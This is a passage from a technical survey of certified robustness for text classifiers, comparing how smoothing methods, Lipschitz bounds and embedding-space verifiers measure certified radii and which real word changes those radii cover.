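| 80% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

(At 50% the formula would allow a radius of 1, but only for a vote that is certain to be unanimous, which no sample can establish.)

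On spam, the median radius equals the ceiling at deletion rates of 80% and 90%, so it reflects the rate the researchers chose. Raising the rate from 80% to 90% more than doubles the median without lowering accuracy. On IMDB, the median stays well below the ceiling. One likely reason is that a single adjective can decide a review's sentiment, and deleting most of the words often removes that adjective.

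In these tests, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to make a prediction and another 4,000 to certify it with 95% confidence. At a deletion rate of 90%, an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds on an A100 graphics card. RanMASK, an older method that replaces words with a mask symbol and certifies only against substitutions, took 13.3 seconds.

### Radii in other units

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, certify four kinds of edit, each with its own random alterations and its own radius.

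| Edit | What the radius adds up | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | each replacement's rank in the word's synonym list | 200 | in a 50-word text, every word may change to any of its four closest synonyms |
| Reordering | the number of places each word moves | 100 | the words may move fewer than 100 places in total |
| Insertion | ℓ2 distances between embeddings | 2 | BERT withstands about 53% of random insertions from a word's five closest neighbours |
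| Deletion | deleted words | 2 | up to two words may disappear |

None of these numbers converts simply into another. Even the substitution radius is not a number of words, since a radius of 200 also covers changing two words, each to its 100th-closest synonym.

The insertion and deletion radii in Text-CRS come with a second condition, because both edits shift other words. The total movement must stay within a reordering radius, which cannot exceed the length of the text. Suppose someone deletes the first word of a 20-word text that fills the model's input. The other 19 words each move one place, and Text-CRS moves the empty slot 19 places to the end. The total is 38, which is more than 20, so the certificate does not cover the deletion, even with a deletion radius of 2. The CERT-ED paper generalises this to any text of more than two words that fills the input, where Text-CRS cannot guarantee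 the prediction against one deletion or insertion at an arbitrary position. It can still cover a deletion near the end, where few words move.

Text-CRS samples 100,000 noisy copies of each input and certifies at 99.9% confidence. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2%, using the best noise level for each dataset, model and type of edit. Their definition of certified accuracy requires a correct prediction and a certificate but no minimum radius, so inputs with very small radii may count.

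Text-CRS reports a 64% improvement over earlier methods under five attacks. The improvement comes almost entirely from scoring SAFER, which covers only substitutions, as zero on the four attacks that insert, delete or reorder words. On the substitution attack, Text-CRS certifies 88.0% of inputs on average and SAFER 86.5%.

CluCERT, the smoothing method of Wang and colleagues, does count replaced words, but not in the original text. A language model first ranks the words by importance and keeps a fixed number n of them. Each copy then retains s of these words at random and replaces the others with similar ones. If an attacker changes d of the n words, the chance that a copy retains at least one changed word is

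Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The certificate holds when the lead exceeds 2γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, stands for how stable the replacement step is.

The radius depends heavily on γ. With n = 10, s = 3 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 1 word if γ is 1 and 4 words if γ is 0.5. The larger radius is a valid guarantee only if the replacement step is as stable as γ = 0.5 implies for every text the certificate covers.

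Changing one word of the original may alter the importance ranking used by the filter, and so change several words of the filtered text. A radius of 2 over the filtered text therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction survives two changes to the original. CluCERT also groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. If that group holds half the copies, a shift of 0.1 in the overall vote can become a shift of 0.2 within the group, so a bound on the overall shift is too small for the group. The mean radius of 1.58 words on SST, quoted earlier, comes from this procedure.

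### Reading the radius off the margin

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that certifies convolutional networks that process text character by character, without enumeration or sampling. LipsLev computes a Lipschitz constant G, an upper bound on how much one character edit can change the margin. Since k edits change the margin by at most kG, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With more than two classes, LipsLev does this for each rival class and keeps the smallest result.

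G is a product of factors, one for each stage of the network.

1. A substitution changes the list of embeddings by at most the largest distance between two characters' embeddings. An insertion or deletion changes it by at most the largest length of any embedding. The first factor is the larger of these two numbers.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and applies one weight matrix to each place in the window. Each character passes through every place in turn, so the layer's factor is the sum of the norms of these matrices.
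3. The last factor is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Insertions and deletions change the number of vectors inside the network, so an ordinary norm cannot measure the difference between the vectors before and after the edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a version of edit distance for lists of vectors, in which inserting a vector adds its norm to the distance.

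Multiplying worst-case factors usually gives a loose bound, as in WARP. Factors of 1.5, 4, 4 and 2 give a G of 48, so a margin of 2.5 certifies no edits. LipsLev therefore trains networks to have a G of 1, so that the same margin certifies two edits. Computing this radius takes a single run of the classifier.

On AG News, LipsLev verified 38.80% of texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. It was at least four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, and its certificates have no chance of error.

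### When two counts can be compared

A radius of 2 edits can be quite a different guarantee from one method to another, because the methods differ in which classifier they certify and how certain the result is.

| Method | Classifier it certifies | What it counts | Copies per certificate | Allowed chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (Yang and colleagues) | the network itself | words replaced from a list | none | none |
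| CERT-ED | a vote | words inserted, deleted or replaced | 4,000 | 5% |
| Text-CRS | a vote | four different units | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| LipsLev | the network itself | characters inserted, deleted or replaced | none | none |

A smoothing certificate covers only the vote, not a single run of the network on the original text. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote for every prediction, which takes many runs of the network. Because a verifier certifies the network itself, comparing its radius with a smoothing radius can't show whether smoothing is tighter.

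The chance of error applies to each input separately. AG News has 7,600 test texts, so an error rate of 5% would allow up to 380 false certificates on average. The actual number is probably much smaller, because a false certificate is likely only when the true vote is close to the threshold. Smoothing is still not strictly sound. A comparison at equal confidence would be fairer. Raising the confidence without adding copies lowers the radii.

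The length of the text and the choice of replacements matter even more. The table shows how many texts are within two substitutions of the original, including the original itself. The last column uses the vocabulary of 50,265 words that the CERT-ED paper assumes.

| Text length | Share of words changed | Five synonyms per word | Any word in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 20% | 1,176 | about 10¹¹ |
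| 200 words | 1% | 498,501 | about 5 × 10¹³ |

The longer text has over 400 times as many variants, but each leaves 99% of it intact. The same radius could be more impressive for either text, depending on the attacker. An attacker limited to a fixed number of words has more choices in the long text, while one limited to a fixed share of the words could make 40 substitutions there.

In CERT-ED's results on IMDB at a deletion rate of 90%, the sizes of the certified sets imply a median radius of 2 for the shortest quarter of reviews and 3 for the longest quarter. These groups average 92 and 461 words, so the share of words that may change falls from about 2.2% to 0.7%, although the radius is larger.

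The CERT-ED paper compares certificates of different shapes by counting the texts each one covers. On AG News, CERT-ED and RanMASK both have a median radius of 2, but the median CERT-ED certificate covers about 2.5 times as many texts because it includes insertions and deletions. The count adds little to a comparison of different radii, since each extra edit multiplies it by roughly ten million. Every string of words also counts equally, though most are nonsense.

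Published figures for AG News differ widely, but they cover different sets of edits. The 2019 model trained with IBP withstood any two typos on 87.1% of texts, but each letter could be replaced by only one neighbouring key, so a text with 721 letters has 721 one-typo variants. LipsLev verified 13.93% of texts at distance 2, allowing any character edit. With an alphabet of 60 characters, a text of the same length then has about 86,000 variants at distance 1.

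CERT-ED and LipsLev are easier to compare on AG News, where CERT-ED's median radius is 2 words, because two word edits are enough to reproduce any single-character edit. At least half the texts have a radius of 2 or more, and CERT-ED's accuracy is 93.3%, so at most 6.7% are misclassified. At least 43% of texts are therefore correctly classified and certified against any one-character edit, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. CERT-ED runs a large pretrained model 5,000 times per text and has a 5% chance of error, whereas LipsLev runs a small convolutional network once.

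## Which real word changes an embedding radius covers

Unlike a radius counted in edits, an embedding radius can define a ball that contains no word except the original. The certificate is then valid but doesn't cover any word replacements.

### Whether the ball contains another word

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the ℓ∞ distance from each token to its nearest neighbour in the embedding table of BERT-tiny, a small pretrained Transformer with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Their certificates for this model use radii of 0.001 to 0.002.

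| Position in the vocabulary | Distance to nearest neighbour | Radius of 0.002 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.030 | 6.7% |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 2.8% |
| Median | 0.106 | 1.9% |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 1.5% |

At these radii, no token's ball contains another token. The radius would have to be 15 times as large to cover the distance between the two closest tokens, and 53 times as large to reach a typical token's nearest neighbour.

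Zhang and colleagues report certifying BERT-tiny's prediction on 95 of 100 SST inputs at a radius of 0.002, with every token perturbed at once. The verifiability rate can therefore be 95% even when the radius covers no word changes. Their bound for the whole network includes an error term estimated by sampling and enlarged by a safety factor, so it is not a strict proof. They chose these radii in advance instead of searching for the largest provable ones, which may be bigger.

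The comparison also assumes that both distances are measured at the same stage of the network. BERT looks up a token's vector, adds a vector for its position and normalises the sum. Adding the position vector doesn't change the distance between two candidate tokens, but normalisation does. If the perturbation is applied after normalisation, the distances between tokens should be measured there too.

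Other models have certified balls that do contain replacement words. In the earlier example from La Malfa and colleagues, "odd" lies inside the certified radius of "strange". Whether a radius covers any replacement depends on the distances between words in the embedding table, which few verification papers report.

### What a ball without other words still covers

Zhang and colleagues say that their certificates target continuous attacks, in which the attacker changes the embedding vectors directly. This requires access to the model's input layer, as in prompt tuning, which feeds a model learned vectors that need not match any token. Someone who can only type text can't make such a change.

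A small ball can also cover numerical changes to the embeddings, such as rounding. Suppose an engineer saves memory by rounding every number in the embedding table to the nearest multiple of 0.002. No coordinate moves by more than 0.001, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 0.001 for all positions in a sentence guarantees that the rounding won't change the prediction on that sentence. The certificate doesn't cover rounding in the rest of the network.

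Synonyms, typos and rephrasings remain outside the certificate. They may well leave the prediction unchanged, but that needs a separate proof.

### Why the raw number has no fixed unit

CROWN-BaF's average ℓ∞ radius on the one-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues is 0.043, which is larger than the distance of 0.030 between BERT-tiny's closest tokens. This does not show that the certified balls in the Yelp model contain other words, because the two models have different embedding tables and neither table has a fixed scale.

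To see why, let f be a network that takes a list of embeddings x, and let c be any positive number. Suppose we multiply every embedding by c and replace f with g(z) = f(z/c), which divides its input by c before applying f.

1. For every text, g(cx) = f(x). The new model gives the same scores as the old one.
2. In any ℓp norm, ‖z − cx‖ = c‖z/c − x‖. A point z is therefore within cε of the new embedding exactly when z/c is within ε of the old one.
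3. So g keeps its prediction throughout a ball of radius cε exactly when f keeps its prediction throughout a ball of radius ε. The exact radius is c times as large.

Multiplying the embeddings by c and then dividing by c inside the model leaves its outputs unchanged but multiplies the certified radius by c. IBP and linear relaxation both handle the division without loss because it is linear, so a radius c times larger gives the same later bounds as before. In the earlier example with margin 2 + 3d₁ + 4d₂, setting c to 10 changes the margin to 2 + 0.3d₁ + 0.4d₂ and the ℓ2 radius from 0.4 to 4.

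The original Transformer multiplies its embeddings by the square root of their number of coordinates, which is about 22.6 for 512 coordinates. A radius measured after this multiplication is 22.6 times the radius measured before it.

Embedding scale affects comparisons of certified radii between models, since training can produce embeddings of different sizes. It doesn't change the ranking of two verifiers tested on the same model, because they share the same scale. The ratio of certified radius to attack radius doesn't depend on scale, because multiplying the embeddings by c multiplies both radii by c.

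### Dividing by another distance

One remedy is to divide the radius by the length of the word's embedding, as Shi and colleagues do when they rank words. Another is to divide by the distance to its nearest neighbour, as in the BERT-tiny table. Both cancel the factor c, but other changes to the embedding table can also leave every prediction the same.

| Change to all embeddings, reversed inside the network | Raw radius | Radius divided by embedding length | Radius divided by neighbour distance |
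|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c | changes | same | same |
| Add the same vector | same | changes | same |
| Multiply one coordinate by c | can change | can change | can change |

Dividing the radius by the neighbour distance is the better of the two options. The result does not depend on where the origin of the space lies, and a value below 1 means that the ball contains no other word.

Dividing the radius by the distance to the nearest neighbour still fails when only one coordinate is stretched. With the same linear margin, suppose the word has two neighbours, which differ from it by (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The ℓ2 radius is 0.4 and the nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, so the ratio is 0.80. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 10 and the network divides it by 10 again, the radius becomes 0.499 and the neighbours are 5 and 1 away. The ratio falls to 0.50, even though the model gives every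 word the same score as before.

The nearest neighbour may also be irrelevant, such as a fragment of a rare word or an antonym. Antonyms can be close because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. A more informative report would list acceptable replacements for each word and give the share that lie inside the ball. This share still depends on the ball's shape, but it counts only changes that a writer might make.

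### Radii as a measure of word importance

Within one sentence and one model, radii can be useful without a fixed unit, because multiplying them all by a factor c doesn't change their order. Shi and colleagues tested whether that order is informative. A word that decides the prediction should have a small radius, because a small change to its embedding should be enough to change the label.

SST gives words a sentiment label from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), and Shi and colleagues scored a word's importance by how far its label is from the neutral value of 2. In each of 100 sentences, they picked the most and the least important word according to each of three rankings, then averaged the scores. They used a one-layer Transformer and ℓ2 distance. The gradient in the last row measures how steeply the output changes when the embedding changes slightly.

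| Words ranked by | Average score, most important word | Average score, least important word |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius divided by embedding length | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Attack radius | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The certified radii separate the two groups best, while the gradient barely distinguishes them. Words with the largest radii are almost perfectly neutral. A score of 0.57 is still modest on a scale that goes up to 2, although some sentences may contain no strongly emotional word.

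The reason certified radii do better than gradients is less clear. If the margin were linear, the radius at each position would be the sentence's margin divided by the size of the gradient there. All positions share the same margin, so ranking words by radius or by gradient would give the same order. The difference must come from the curvature of the network, slack in the verifier's bounds, or dividing the radii by embedding length. Shi and colleagues attribute it to certified bounds holding over a whole neighbourhood, but they don't report scores for undivided radii, which would show how much the division contributes.

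The test supports using certified radii to explain a shallow model's prediction, but it doesn't show that the balls contain any of the words a writer might substitute.

### Measuring the embedding gap

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, study what they call the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it is meant to represent. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, and some sentences with a different meaning may fall inside it.

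Unlike the work above on word-level balls, their setup uses an encoder to turn a whole sentence into one vector. A small two-layer classifier with 30 inputs then assigns the class, and the verifier analyses only this classifier. One dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. Both are relevant to chatbots that must disclose that they are machines or avoid giving medical advice.

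Casadio and colleagues report the share of regions that a verifier proves, which they call verifiability. They add a second measure, generalisability, to estimate how much real language the regions contain. To compute it, they generate altered versions of the sentences, embed them and count the share that land inside any of the regions:

generalisability = (variants inside at least one region) / (all variants).

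Programs create the variants through changes such as swapped letters, deleted or repeated words, and different verb tenses. They make each kind of change four times per sentence at random places, which gives 144,500 variants of the 3,400 questions about robots.

### Boxes around real variants

An ℓ∞ ball extends equally far in every coordinate, whether or not sentences vary in that direction. Casadio and colleagues instead generate several variants of a sentence and enclose their embeddings in a hyper-rectangle, a box whose sides can have different lengths. They rotate the coordinates beforehand so the boxes fit the data more closely. Jia and colleagues apply a similar idea to single words with their synonym boxes.

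A hyper-rectangle can have a much smaller volume than a cube that covers the same variant. Suppose a sentence has one variant that differs from it by 0.1 in half of the 30 coordinates and by 0.01 in the rest. A cube centred on the sentence has to be 0.2 wide in every coordinate to reach the variant. The hyper-rectangle is 0.1 wide in half of the coordinates and 0.01 wide in the others, so its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁴.

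Casadio and colleagues compared the two shapes with ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and Marabou, a complete one. The hyper-rectangles for R-U-A-Robot enclose word-level changes, and those for the medical queries enclose rewrites by Polyjuice, a program that generates altered sentences.

| Dataset | Regions | Variants inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | not given |
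| R-U-A-Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| R-U-A-Robot | hyper-rectangles | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | not given |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical | hyper-rectangles | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost none of the variants, 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Cubes ten times as wide contain far more variants, but the verifiers succeed on few of these wider cubes.

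Hyper-rectangles do better on both measures. On R-U-A-Robot, they have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, so their advantage comes mainly from their shape. On the medical data, they have 200 times the volume of the cubes, which in 30 dimensions means sides only about 19% longer. They contain about the same share of variants as the cubes, but ERAN proves ten times as many hyper-rectangles as cubes.

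Casadio and colleagues raised the share of hyper-rectangles that Marabou verified further, to 45.12% on R-U-A-Robot and 82.24% on the medical data, by training classifiers to resist attacks inside the hyper-rectangles. When the classifiers were trained on the larger cubes instead, Marabou still verified more hyper-rectangles than cubes: 41.93% against 18.46% on R-U-A-Robot, and 66.22% against 62.57% on the medical data.

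However, the column for variants counts those inside any region, proved or not, so the share covered by proofs may be lower than 47.67%. The test also favours the hyper-rectangles on R-U-A-Robot, because six of the eleven kinds of change used to generate the test variants were also used to build them. Other kinds of rephrasing might fall outside the hyper-rectangles more often.

A later experiment counts only variants inside proved hyper-rectangles. With a robustly trained classifier, these make up 21.65% of the variants on R-U-A-Robot and 70.60% on the medical data, almost the same as the shares of hyper-rectangles proved, 21.89% and 73.47%. The shares probably match so closely because the experiment tests the same variants that Casadio and colleagues used to build the hyper-rectangles. Each of these variants lies inside its own hyper-rectangle, so the result is weak evidence about unseen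 phrasings.

In the same experiment, the regions from two larger GPT-based encoders had volumes more than 50 orders of magnitude greater than those from a small BERT-based one, and Marabou proved fewer of them. Casadio and colleagues link the lower rates to the larger volumes. But volume has no fixed unit either, since multiplying 30-dimensional embeddings by c multiplies every volume by c³⁰. Some of the difference in volume could reflect the scale of the encoders' outputs, which doesn't affect how hard the proof is.

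### Whether the variants keep their meaning

A box around generated variants is useful only if the variants belong to the same class as the original sentence. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the listener is human, so if it lies in a proved region, the classifier is guaranteed to give it the wrong label.

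Some changes of meaning leave the correct label the same. Vicuna turned "How long will I be contagious?" into a question about how many years, which is still a medical query. But negation can make the correct label unclear. Casadio and colleagues say they left it out for medical queries for this reason, citing the change from "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain", although a footnote lists negation among the changes used on those queries.

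They suggest checking variants with human judges, word overlap and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way. It takes little compute, but it depends on the embeddings capturing meaning. If an encoder places a sentence with a different meaning close to the original, a filter that uses similar embeddings may wrongly accept it.

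Casadio and colleagues therefore also test for embedding errors, which occur when sentences of the opposite class fall inside a proved region. For the trained R-U-A-Robot classifier with the small encoder, 101 of 40,270 opposite-class variants fell into 3 of the 3,400 hyper-rectangles. Marabou had proved only about 744 of the hyper-rectangles, so the error rate among proved regions is about 0.4% instead of the reported 0.09%. The test found no embedding errors on the medical data with this encoder.

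The harm from such an error depends on the use. A chatbot that says it is a machine when nobody asked is a nuisance. But if the proved region were meant to contain only safe requests, the filter would be guaranteed to let through any dangerous request inside it.

### Synonyms at every position

Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to measure radii and also to certify Transformers against the kind of attack that Jia and colleagues studied, in which every word can change to a synonym at once. The synonym proof again covers a known list of replacements and needs no radius.

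For a sentence of 20 words with five synonyms for each word, such a proof covers 6²⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁵) texts. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences where checking every text would take two to three orders of magnitude longer. Casadio and colleagues describe DeepT as designed for synonym attacks, but also say that zonotope methods do not account for meaning. Both can be true, because the zonotope is purely geometric and the synonym list supplies the knowledge of language.

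The guarantee's usefulness then depends on the quality of the substitutes in the list. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) examined four common ways of generating substitutes and found that many of the resulting substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The checks that attacks use to reject bad substitutes missed many of them.

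The examples come from news items. An attack called PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist analysing a poisoned politician's blood. Another attack, TextFooler, replaced "stricken parent" with "bereaved parenting" in the phrase "stricken parent firm". Each substitute is related to some sense of the original word, but not the sense used in the sentence. A fixed list of synonyms for each word can't solve this, because the right synonyms depend on the context.

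Bad entries in a list don't make a certificate unsound, because a proof that covers "blood", "lineage" and a valid synonym still covers the valid one. But they make the region larger than necessary, so the verifier may fail because of a word that no careful writer would use. Some entries also make the wrong behaviour a condition of passing. If a list for film reviews contained a word of opposite sentiment, a good classifier should change its answer, and would fail the test for doing so. The proof doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list unless they happen to lie in the region.

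### A verifier as one component

Liu and colleagues concede that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words, and that their experiments with BuFFeT share this limitation. They defend the approach as general, because a verifier that works directly on vectors also suits audio and images, where small continuous changes produce real inputs. For text, they propose using BuFFeT as an off-the-shelf component in a pipeline like that of Casadio and colleagues, which would supply hyper-rectangles containing meaningful words.

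The change would be easy to make. A linear-relaxation verifier uses the shape of the region only when it turns a linear bound W·x + b into a number. For a hyper-rectangle with midpoint m and half-widths r₁, r₂ and so on, the smallest value is

W·m + b − (|W₁|r₁ + |W₂|r₂ + …).

If all the half-widths equal ε, this is the usual formula for an ℓ∞ ball. BuFFeT's planes for products inside attention would work as before.

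But BuFFeT would not help in the pipeline that Casadio and colleagues tested, because their verified classifier has no attention layers and so has none of the products that BuFFeT bounds more tightly. It would help in a pipeline that builds a box for each word and verifies the whole Transformer, as in the synonym experiments with DeepT. Liu and colleagues did not test BuFFeT in such a pipeline.

Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue more broadly that a certificate removes concern about any synonym attack within the ball. This is correct, but they give no distances between words in their models, so the ball may not contain any synonyms. They also mention variations in tokenisation as a threat that certification can address. But splitting a word into a different number of tokens changes the length of the input, and every point in their perturbation set has the same number of vectors as the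 original, so no radius covers that change.
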